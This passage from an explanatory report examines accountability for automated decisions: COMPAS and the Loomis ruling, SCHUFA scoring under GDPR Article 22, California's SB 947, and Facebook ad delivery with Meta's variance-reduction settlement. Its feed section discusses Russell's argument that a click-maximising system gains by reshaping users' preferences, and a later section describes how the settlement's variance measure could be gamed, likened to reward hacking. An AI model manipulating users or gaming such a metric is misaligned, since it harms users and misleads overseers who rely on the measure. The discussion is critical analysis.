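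The remedies suit some of these harms better than others. A claimant can use an explanation to appeal a cut in her benefits, but explaining why the nearest fire company closed is of little use to a resident whose building is burning. That resident needed the city to test the model before relying on it. The proposed impact assessments, Canada's expert reviews and the software verification that Kroll and colleagues recommended could each have led to such a test.

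Responsibility falls mainly on the deployer, which is nearly always a public body. Canada's Directive is the most specific, because it specifies whose approval a dangerous system needs. Developers appear mostly as vendors whose trade secrets make accountability harder. The New York task force agreed that this problem needed more study but made no detailed proposal.

Local Law 49 covered only city agencies, so it excluded private deployers even when the word "decision" could easily cover what their systems did, such as controlling who enters a building. Two tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, an apartment complex in Brooklyn, told the task force's second forum that their landlord planned to install face recognition at the entrance. A chair and another member later met the tenants' association, but the task force had no mandate to make recommendations about a landlord.

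### The rules since 2019

Koo's reporting bill became Local Law 35 of 2022, which requires city agencies to report each year on their automated decision systems. Under a separate city law, private employers that use software to substantially assist or replace their own judgement in employment decisions must audit it for bias and publish the results, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Under the city's guidance, an employer does not have to act on what the audit finds. But ignoring a bad result has become riskier, because New York State amended its Human Rights Law in December 2025 to expressly recognise claims of disparate impact.

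The City Council also returned to the idea of a task force. QNS's *Bills outlining civil service protections against artificial intelligence and discrimination* (2025) reports that the council passed a bill on 18 December 2025 to create a group that would study how AI and algorithmic tools affect city employees. The group would meet at least twice a year and give employees a formal way to describe their experiences. At the time of the report, the bill was waiting for the mayor's signature.

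Canada kept its system of levels when it amended the Directive in 2023. The original Directive covered only services to outside clients, which excluded decisions about federal employees. The amendments extended it to services inside government, so it can now cover those decisions too.

The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* traces the history of a New York State law on automated decision-making in government. Legislators introduced it in June 2023 as an accountability and transparency law, and later added protections for public employees. They have since repealed the accountability duties and extended the job protections to most public employers in the state. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours wider use of AI in government, objects to the job protections because they stop agencies from giving employees' tasks to software. People affected by the agencies' decisions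 have a different reason to object, since the repealed duties were the part of the law meant to make those decisions accountable.

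## Scores that advise a human: COMPAS in US courts and SCHUFA in Germany

New York's law covered software that officials use to "make or assist in making" decisions, so it included programs that only advise. Amodei and colleagues had given such programs low priority in 2016 because recommendations to people typically do limited harm. Two legal disputes tested how much protection a human decision-maker provides. In Wisconsin, a judge read a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk before sentencing him. In Germany, a credit agency argued that it made no decisions about people because banks made the final decision on each loan.

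### Error rates in Broward County

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, the US company Northpointe, scores people from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records.

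In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a test of these scores and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted someone as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. The main comparison covered the 7,214 people with at least two years of records and treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

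| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend: rated low / higher risk | 990 / 805 | 1,139 / 349 |
| Reoffended: rated low / higher risk | 532 / 1,369 | 461 / 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. For black defendants it was 805 out of 1,795, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The *false negative rate*, the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated low risk, was higher for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

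Northpointe replied by citing the *positive predictive value* (PPV), shown in the last row of the table. This is the share of people rated higher risk who went on to reoffend. It was similar for both races, so a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for each. Statisticians call this *predictive parity*.

ProPublica's data had a flaw, but it does not explain the gap in error rates. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in building the two-year sample left too many reoffenders in it and raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorted the predictive values but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did.

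### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring quantities that constrain each other. Let *p* be the *base rate*, the share of a group that reoffends, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. Then, for any group and any cutoff between low and higher risk:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

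The formula follows from counting people. Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 defendants.

- In a group with a base rate of 0.5, 600 people reoffend and the score flags 65% of them, or 390. Since those 390 must be 60% of everyone flagged, the score flags 650 people in all, and 260 of them do not reoffend. That is 260 of the 600 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 43%.
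- In a group with a base rate of 0.4, 480 people reoffend and the score flags 312. It flags 520 people in all, of whom 208 do not reoffend. That is 208 of 720, or about 29%.

Nothing in this example has malfunctioned. The program need not know anyone's race, and engineers could search its code and find no bug. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with the same PPV for both groups had to have different false positive rates, different false negative rates, or both.

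Making the error rates equal would make the same rating predict different chances of reoffending in the two groups. If both groups in the example had a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 35%, a higher-risk rating would mean a 68% chance of reoffending in the first group and 59% in the second. A judge who treated the two ratings alike would then overestimate the second group's risk compared with the first's. Chouldechova thought equalizing the error rates was sometimes the best choice, and suggested using a different cutoff for each group as one way to do it. In a criminal court, that would mean giving two people with the same score different labels because of their race.

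To lower the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants without changing the PPV, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend.

Chouldechova's identity makes some disparity unavoidable under predictive parity, but it does not show that all of the disparity in Broward County was. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. COMPAS also uses information such as education and employment, which could account for some of the remaining disparity, but the identity does not determine whether COMPAS should use that information.

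The base rates are also open to doubt, because reoffending enters the data only when police catch the offender. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 60% of each group reoffended, but police caught five in six of the offenders in one group and two in three in the other, the recorded base rates would be 0.5 and 0.4, as in the example, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. This is the target variable problem again, since COMPAS predicts an outcome that institutions record in place of the one they care about.

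The harm a false positive does depends on what follows from the rating. If a court sentenced every higher-risk defendant to a year in jail and jailed no one else, the error rates in the example mean that people in the first group who never reoffend would spend an average of 1.7 months longer in jail than their counterparts in the second. If the court instead offered higher-risk defendants a place in a treatment programme, the same errors would give the first group more help.

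### Loomis and his judge

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to lock someone up.

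The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision, and the risk assessment. The sentences came to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that this had violated his right to due process because he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula, the score described a group instead of him, and it took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence in July 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, accepted that Northpointe treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret. She wrote that Loomis could still check the 21 questions and answers attached to his report, including one that gave his number of arrests as 12, and could argue that other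 facts made the scores wrong.

This lets a defendant correct a mistaken arrest count, but it doesn't help if the count is right and the formula gives it too much weight. The rights that Citron and Pasquale proposed would have helped with both.

The court allowed judges to use COMPAS within limits. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether officials can safely supervise him in the community. The judge must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Every report with a COMPAS score must warn that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that nobody has validated them on Wisconsin's population. It must also warn that some studies have raised the question of whether the scores overrate the risk of minority offenders, and that Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections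 staff and not for sentencing. According to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer had said that he did not design it for sentencing.

These warnings are hard to act on. A judge who learns that a score may overstate minority offenders' risk still does not know whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or a 5, or to ignore it.

### How much the score mattered

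At sentencing, the judge in the Loomis case listed the COMPAS score among his reasons for refusing probation. At a later hearing, after Loomis had challenged the sentence, he said he had used the score to corroborate his other findings and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same". Bradley accepted the later account and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight.

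The judge's later statement is weak evidence because he was defending his own sentence, and few people can reliably say what they would have decided without a number they have already seen. The state has better support from Loomis's lawyer, who said he would not have challenged the same sentence if it had not mentioned COMPAS. That suggests the other reasons were enough to make the sentence lawful, but the score may still have influenced a judge who could have chosen a shorter sentence.

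Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the limit in a separate opinion. She wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. The distinction is clear enough in principle, but a judge who depends on the score and one who only glances at it can give the same explanation in court, provided both mention the defendant's record.

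Justice Shirley Abrahamson was more worried about whether judges understood the tool. She recalled that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and had received few answers. The court had also refused, over her objection, to accept a brief from Northpointe. She wanted any judge who considers a score to explain its strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least give an appeals court something to examine.

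One judge's explanations are weak evidence about judges in general. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with an assessment such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases. Northpointe's user guide recommended encouraging staff to use their professional judgement and override the score where appropriate. A count of how often judges override the score would be more informative than their explanations, but it would not show how much the score influenced them. A judge who agrees with the score in nine cases out of ten may be following it, or may be reaching the same conclusion from the same criminal record.

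### Four places to look for the fault

The complaint about Loomis's sentence could concern the formula, the score, the judge or the institution that adopted the program. If the problem is the *formula*, the harm is secrecy or inaccuracy, Northpointe is responsible, and the remedy is to disclose the formula to defendants or test it. Disclosure might reveal little. In a study Abrahamson cites, a model with only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. Removing a suspect input can also make the scores less accurate. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, in a county that did not use Northpointe's separate test for women. A formula that leaves out sex will therefore tend to exaggerate women's risk, which was Bradley's reason for rejecting that part of Loomis's argument.

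Publishing the formula would not remove the racial disparity either, since Chouldechova's identity applies equally to public and secret formulas. Detecting that harm requires comparing thousands of scores with what people later did. The remedy is to choose which errors to equalise and where to put the cutoff, or to use the scores only where a mistaken high rating does little damage. Statisticians can lay out the options, but choosing between them means deciding how to treat defendants, and an elected body or a court has a better claim to make that decision than a software company.

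The Wisconsin court focused on the judge. On this view, the harm is excessive trust in the score, and the remedies are warnings, reasons independent of the score, and appeals. These remedies suit a defendant who can point to something in his own transcript, but they are badly suited to addressing a disparity between groups, because each judge sees one score at a time and each sentence may look reasonable on its own.

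The last candidate is the *institution that adopted COMPAS*. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections, not the courts, selected it in 2012 for its own officers, and the scores then reached judges through presentence reports. The harm here is that a tool for planning supervision and treatment came to be used in sentencing without a local test. New York State had studied COMPAS on its own population and found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 report advised California's corrections department against using it on individuals. A 2010 report was more favourable, although the scale for violent crime still fell short of the usual standard. Bradley allowed Wisconsin to keep showing judges the scores without doing such a study, as long as they came with a warning that it had not done one.

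Safety researchers had concepts that covered some of these problems. They could have described arrests as a poor proxy for crime, or Wisconsin's defendants as different from the population whose data was used to build COMPAS. But neither description addresses the responsibility of the department that gave judges the scores, or how Loomis could challenge his.

### When a credit score is the decision

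European law addressed the same problem in Article 22 of the GDPR. As A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* summarises it, the article applies only to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. It prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. Even under the contract exception, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

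The obvious way around this rule is to have a person make the final decision. SCHUFA, a leading German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will make their payments and passes it to banks, which then decide whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions itself, because any harm to the borrower came from the bank's independent choice.

The dispute began when a lender refused credit to a consumer because of a SCHUFA score. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that the consumer asked how the scoring worked and asked for data to be erased. An administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*. OQ is the anonymous consumer and Land Hessen is the German state of Hesse; SCHUFA intervened in the case.

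The CJEU held that producing the score is an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. As Verfassungsblog (2023), an online forum on constitutional law, explains, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that too low a score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It was also concerned that borrowers would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because they could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank would usually not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

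In Roggensack's terms, the bank relied on the score rather than merely considering it. The two courts agree more than their results suggest, since both make the law depend on how much weight a person gives the score. They differ on what happens when that weight is too great. In Wisconsin, the sentence would be defective and the judge would have to resentence the defendant, but Northpointe would owe the defendant nothing. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that EU duties under Article 22 fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The agency, which built the score, is also the party best able to explain it.

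An awkward consequence of this solution is that SCHUFA's duties depend on what its customers do. The same person's score could be a decision when a bank follows it automatically, but only information when a bank interviews every applicant. Frequent refusals don't prove that a bank relies on the score. If it refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its staff may be following the score, or they may see the same unpaid bills in the file. The CJEU didn't have to settle that question because the Wiesbaden court had already described the bank as relying heavily on the score. A court that has to establish this for itself will need to know what the bank does when the score and the rest of the file conflict.

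The ruling also did not make credit scoring illegal. The National Law Review notes that the CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

### Article 22 in late 2026

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law that it presents as simplification. The dispute concerns the word "necessary" in the exception for contracts. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that the proposal would let companies judge necessity by how they had designed a service. A lender could employ no staff to read applications, and then argue that this made automated refusals necessary.

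Member states at first resisted the Commission's change, and an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, would have deleted it, according to the German news report *Datenschutz-Reform*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) records that the Council agreed its negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026. That position is not law, and the European Parliament still had to adopt its own before the two could negotiate a final text with the Commission, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Until they finish, the existing Article 22 applies, as does the CJEU's reading of "decision".

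### California's rule on firing

A California statute distinguishes between degrees of reliance on automated systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists it as Chapter 859 of that year's statutes. The act takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers decisions to discipline or dismiss employees.

The law's definition of an automated decision system is similar to those in New York and Canada. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, it covers computational processes that produce a score, classification or recommendation "used to assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking" and that materially affect people. The process must come from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and the law exempts calculators, databases and spam filters. The duties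 depend on how the employer uses the output.

A warehouse might score its packers on how many parcels they scan an hour. If the software dismisses the slowest packer by itself, the employer has relied "solely" on the system, which the law forbids. If a manager dismisses her mainly because of her score, the employer has "primarily" relied on it. A person must then corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the packer in writing that it used the system and whom she can contact. She can also ask for a description of the data about her. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the score, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

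This gives the packer more protection than Loomis had, because the reviewer must check the score and discard it if it fails. But the reviewer is allowed to corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the score. If the packer's scanner missed every tenth parcel, the scanning records will agree with her low score because both contain the same error. Speaking to her supervisor might reveal the problem, but the law permits interviews and personnel files as evidence without requiring them.

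The statute also does not define "primarily relies". A manager who wants to avoid the extra duties could say she considered the score alongside several other factors, much as Loomis's judge did. The employee would then have to show how much the score really mattered, usually without access to the manager's other cases.

The act is narrower than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that the earlier bill would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. The 2026 act protects a packer who is dismissed partly because of a score, but not an applicant who is rejected because of a similar score.

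## Facebook's news feed and advertisement delivery, described both ways

In the Loomis and SCHUFA cases, a person saw the score before it affected the defendant or borrower. At Facebook, software alone picks each post and advertisement while the user scrolls. In 2019 both groups wrote about this kind of software. Russell's *Human Compatible* used social media feeds as an example of machines with a badly chosen objective. That March, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook (now Meta) with discrimination in housing ads.

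### How the auction ranks ads

A news feed ranks posts largely by how likely the user is to engage with them, for example by clicking or commenting. Ads also compete on price. Whenever there is room for an ad, Facebook runs an auction among the ads whose target audience includes that user, and shows the one with the highest total value. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

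Total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Advertisers generally set a budget, and Facebook's software bids on their behalf.

Suppose a landlord bids $2 per click on an ad for a flat, and the software predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women would click. Ignoring ad quality, showing the ad is worth 6 cents for a man and 2 cents for a woman. If the best rival ad is always worth 4 cents, every man sees the flat and no woman does, even though women make up a quarter of the people who would click in an audience with equal numbers of each. The value of rival ads varies between auctions, so the split is usually less extreme, but an auction can still turn a modest difference in predicted interest into a large difference in who sees the ad.

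### Russell's click-maximiser

Russell was concerned with what a feed does to its users over time. In a passage quoted in Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us*, he wrote that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but directly influence billions of people. Their designers typically have them maximise the chance that a user clicks. Russell argued that an algorithm does this better by changing the user's preferences to make her more predictable than by looking for items she already likes, and that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably.

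A feed can get more clicks when its users are more predictable. Suppose a feed shows a user one item each evening, when she is in the mood for either football or politics, and she clicks only if the item suits her mood. If the two moods are equally common, even the best choice of item gets a click only half the time. If months of political posts leave her in the mood for politics nine evenings out of ten, the feed can get a click nine times out of ten by showing her politics, even though she is no more inclined to click than before.

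A simpler example shows when a system would bring about such a change. The user clicks on item A with probability 0.5 every time she sees it. She clicks on item B with probability 0.4 the first time and 0.7 every time after that. Over ten showings, the expected clicks are:

- Item A: 10 × 0.5 = 5.
- Item B: 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7.

A system that maximises only the next click shows A every time. A system that adds up the clicks over all ten showings starts with B, even though B is less likely to be clicked the first time. Counting just two showings is enough to favour B, which gets 1.1 clicks to A's 1.

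The one-step system can also end up showing B by chance. If a friend sends the user item B once, her chance of clicking on it rises to 0.7. From then on, a one-step system with accurate predictions will prefer B to A, reinforcing a change it did not cause. This makes Russell's claim hard to test, because users of a feed with no foresight could also drift towards items that change them. We also can't tell from the numbers whether the change is bad, since item B could be a conspiracy theory or a series of chess lessons.

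### Do deployed systems plan ahead?

The auction formula resembles the one-step system because it scores a single showing of an ad and has no term for the ad's effect on the user's later clicks. Some other recommenders do account for later behavior. Google, for example, has tested systems on YouTube that estimate long-run engagement.

Meta's use of reinforcement learning in its ad auction does not by itself mean that the software plans. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe a controller that adjusts bids on housing ads. They say the controller's actions do not influence future states, so it can choose whichever action gives the most immediate reward. They call this behaviour "greedy" and reject the usual methods for learning long-term value as unnecessarily complex.

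This is a reason not to infer from the term "reinforcement learning" alone that a system reshapes its users. But it is not evidence that feeds leave users unchanged, because Meta's engineers assumed that the controller's decisions don't affect the data it uses to represent each user. That data is a numerical summary of the user's activity, which Meta refreshes daily. Someone who saw more housing ads and began clicking on them would presumably get a different summary. The effect is probably small for housing ads, and ignoring it made the problem much easier to solve.

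Russell's argument that a far-sighted click-maximiser would gain by changing its users is sound, given a user like the one in the example. His claim that social media feeds have learned to do this needs evidence that the feeds plan and that their users became more predictable as a result, but Meta's paper provides no evidence of either.

### Job ads with one audience and different viewers

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, studied a harm that a system can cause without planning. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads and looked at who saw them. In the main comparisons, they ran the ads at the same time with the same target audience and budget, so the ads faced the same competition. Any difference in who saw them had to come from the ads themselves and how Facebook delivered them.

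Facebook reports the sex of an ad's viewers but not their race, so the researchers estimated race from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race and address, to build an audience of white voters from one group of cities and black voters from another. They could then estimate viewers' race from Facebook's report on where people saw the ad.

The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, and paid Facebook to optimise for clicks. The lumber industry ads reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white, while the janitor ads reached one over 65% female and over 75% black. Some supermarket cashier ads went to an audience that was 85% women. The audiences for housing ads also varied by race, from an estimated 27% white for a luxury rental to 49% white for a cheap house to buy.

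The researchers also tested whether viewers' reactions had caused the skew. They ran one ad for bodybuilding and another for cosmetics, and swapped the pictures after about six and a half hours. Within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, although neither sex's click rate had changed significantly. In another test they made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the ads targeted all US users, those with hidden "masculine" pictures reached an audience that was 58% male, against 44% for the hidden "feminine" ones. Since viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, Facebook's software had evidently classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

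Prices also affected who saw an ad. The same ad's audience was over 55% men on a very low daily budget and under 45% men on a high one, probably because other advertisers bid more for women. A small employer could therefore reach mostly men even if neither its ad nor Facebook's predictions contained a stereotype, and removing the predictions from the auction would not remove this part of the skew.

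These results cover only the researchers' own ads, so they don't show how skewed job or housing ads are in general. They also don't show that Facebook's predictions were wrong. If women really are less likely to click on a lumber ad, a perfect predictor would still send it mostly to men, and by Amodei and colleagues' test the fault would lie in the objective. The advertiser had asked for clicks, not for a male audience. The test with transparent pictures is more striking because the researchers had asked Facebook to optimise for reach, and the skew still appeared.

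Both descriptions fit this harm well. The auction's designers wanted to show people relevant ads and got a segregated job market as a by-product, which is close to what Amodei and colleagues call an accident. It is also a disparate impact, because a neutral rule about predicted clicks produced it. However, neither description would have helped a woman who never saw the lumber ad to complain, because she received no refusal to contest and did not know there was anything to ask about. Researchers needed a controlled experiment to find the pattern.

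### HUD's charge

HUD reached a similar conclusion without the experiment in its *Charge of Discrimination*, dated 28 March 2019, six days before Ali and colleagues first published their paper. The charge divides Facebook's advertising into two phases. In the targeting phase, the advertiser chooses an "eligible audience". Facebook had provided a button for excluding men or women, a map on which advertisers could draw a red line around areas to exclude, and categories such as "moms of grade school kids". In the delivery phase, Facebook picks the "actual audience" from the eligible audience.

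Earlier criticism had focused on targeting, which Facebook had just agreed to change. On the day of the charge, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2019) noted that a settlement with civil rights groups would remove discriminatory targeting options for housing, job and credit ads by September. But those limits could make delivery matter more, because an advertiser who has to accept a broad audience leaves Facebook more choice over who sees the ad.

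HUD alleged that Facebook alone controls delivery, using sex and close proxies for other protected characteristics. It said a landlord who wanted a diverse audience could not get one if the software predicted that some groups would ignore the ad. Targeting those groups directly would not work either, and Facebook might then not show the ad at all. In an old help page that HUD quoted, Facebook told advertisers that the system would automatically spend more of the budget on men if they were cheaper and more available than women. Ali and colleagues later measured this price effect.

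According to Ali and colleagues, Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system created discrimination. Their paper provided some evidence, although a skewed audience is not necessarily illegal. Romer-Friedman, a lawyer for workers who was involved in several of the lawsuits Facebook had just settled, told ProPublica that his side had been making HUD's point about the delivery algorithm for nearly a year in an age discrimination case.

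Who chose an ad's audience was also a legal question. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act broadly protects US internet platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. Facebook had argued in earlier litigation that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads." Ali and colleagues called this misleading because advertisers who gave identical instructions got very different audiences. They also warned that advertisers might become liable for skewed ad delivery they could not see.

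### The settlement and its controller

Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, so the case passed to the Justice Department, which sued Meta and announced a settlement on the same day in June 2022. The complaint alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also had to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system to reduce disparities in the delivery of housing ads. If the new system failed to satisfy the department, the agreement would end and the lawsuit would continue.

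Meta's Variance Reduction System compares each ad's eligible audience with the people who see the ad. It weights the eligible audience by how many ads of any kind each member sees. If women make up 50% of that weighted audience but receive 35% of the ad's showings, the variance is 15%, the share of showings that would have to move from men to women to close the gap. The system also measures variance by race, which it estimates from surnames and zip codes.

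The controller described by Timmaraju and colleagues then changes bids. In training, it gained a point for raising an ad's bid when the user's group had seen too little of the ad, and lost a point when the group had seen too much. Its inputs did not include the user's sex or race. To protect privacy, the engineers gave it only the total score for a batch of users, with random noise added, so training had to infer which decisions had earned the points.

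For the landlord's flat, more than doubling the bid for women would lift the ad's value above the rival's 4 cents. Cutting the bid for men by more than a third would also remove the difference between men and women, but then nobody would see the ad. Meta tried both kinds of adjustment in a two-week live test. Raising bids alone reduced the number of ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. A version that could also lower bids reduced it by 76% and 54%.

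The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that, by the end of that year, the variance had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and for 81.0% by estimated race. Guidehouse, a consultancy, would check Meta's figures, and the court would oversee compliance until 27 June 2026. Guidehouse had issued five reports by the end of 2024, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

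The controller that resulted from the civil rights lawsuit is an intelligent agent, because it takes the variance as input, adjusts bids and has a reward function. The lawyers had not set out to design an agent, but they had defined a quantity for Meta to reduce, and reinforcement learning was a natural way to reduce it.

### Testing the remedy in 2025

A measure like this can also be a bad objective. Imana and colleagues point out that the settlement's variance is calculated from showings, not people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero, assuming the eligible audience is evenly split. The settlement therefore has the same weakness that makes reward hacking possible. Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, however many people see it. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all showings, so a company could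 in principle meet the race target while leaving most showings uncorrected. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta did this.

They then tested the system from outside. Advertisers must declare housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things, such as hair care and golf, and ran each one twice for a day on a $20 budget. They declared one copy of each as a housing ad, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

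This part of the result is weaker than it looks because the researchers could not see the eligible audience that Meta uses and estimated it by averaging the delivery of the ads that had the system switched on. Those ads were bound to look fairly close to the target as long as they resembled each other. The findings on cost do not depend on that estimate. Across 36 pairs, the system reduced the average number of people who saw an ad by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.02%.

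In four of six tests, both groups in the comparison saw less of the hair-product ad, so the gap between them narrowed partly because the better-served group lost out. When the researchers instead split the same budget into four equal campaigns, for black men, black women, white men and white women, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so the loss was not inevitable.

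Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. In three repetitions with the hair-product ad, black users made up 43–44% of the audience when the researchers declared it as housing, 55–60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad, and 60–65% without the system. The researchers tested only one product this way, but the results suggest that the system had much less effect on job and credit ads, which no court required it to cover.

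### A better objective, or someone to enforce it

Russell proposed a different kind of objective. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) sets out his three principles: a machine should aim only to realise human preferences, should start out uncertain what they are, and should learn about them ultimately from human behaviour. A feed built this way would treat a click as evidence of what the user wants rather than as the goal.

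The click example raises a difficulty for this proposal because the user's behaviour suggests that she prefers A to B before she is shown B once, and B to A afterwards. Designing a feed to serve her preferences requires deciding whether the earlier or the later ones should count, and her clicks cannot settle that. Behaviour also gives no information about people the system has already passed over, since a woman cannot click on a flat she never sees. Russell's machine, being uncertain about preferences, would at least have a reason to explore, as Kroll and colleagues wanted hiring software to do.

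How many women ought to see a job ad is a question of fairness between people, which even a perfect account of each user's preferences would not settle. In the Meta case, the Justice Department negotiated an answer, and it could demand evidence and return to court if Meta fell short. But negotiators who know little about auctions can choose a poor measure, and the checks were limited. Imana and colleagues report that Meta pays the reviewer, Guidehouse, which works from totals that Meta supplies, runs no ads of its own and receives no information about costs. A safety researcher asked to look for ways to meet the variance target without helping anyone might have found, before the parties signed, that showing one woman the ad 100 times could count toward it.

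The two descriptions differ less over responsibility here than they did in Wisconsin, because Meta both builds and runs the system. Russell criticizes the designers who chose to optimize for clicks, and they work for the company that HUD charged. The main difference is the advertiser, who is left out of the description of a feed and its user even though her bid is part of the objective. She has duties under housing law, and before 2019 much of the criticism was about how she might misuse targeting. Other advertisers' bids also make some people expensive to reach, but neither description gives a reason to hold those advertisers responsible.

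By 2026, states had taken legal action on the subject Russell wrote about. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that a group of states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding the risks, which Meta denied. A court approved a settlement with 29 states on 26 August. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026) puts the expected payment at about $12.2 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion if conditions such as similar commitments from other platforms are met. Meta admitted no liability, so the settlement doesn't establish that Meta's ranking changed anyone.

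The settlement's terms include limits on teenagers' use at night and an optional feed that shows them their connections' posts in chronological order. This option removes the ranking objective rather than trying to improve it. An independent auditor will have what California's attorney general calls "expansive access to information and resources", which sounds like considerably more than Guidehouse had. But the auditor's task is to check that Meta carries out the agreed changes. The published terms do not call for a separate investigation into whether the ordinary feed has learned to make its users more predictable.

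## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: who answers for a machine that acts

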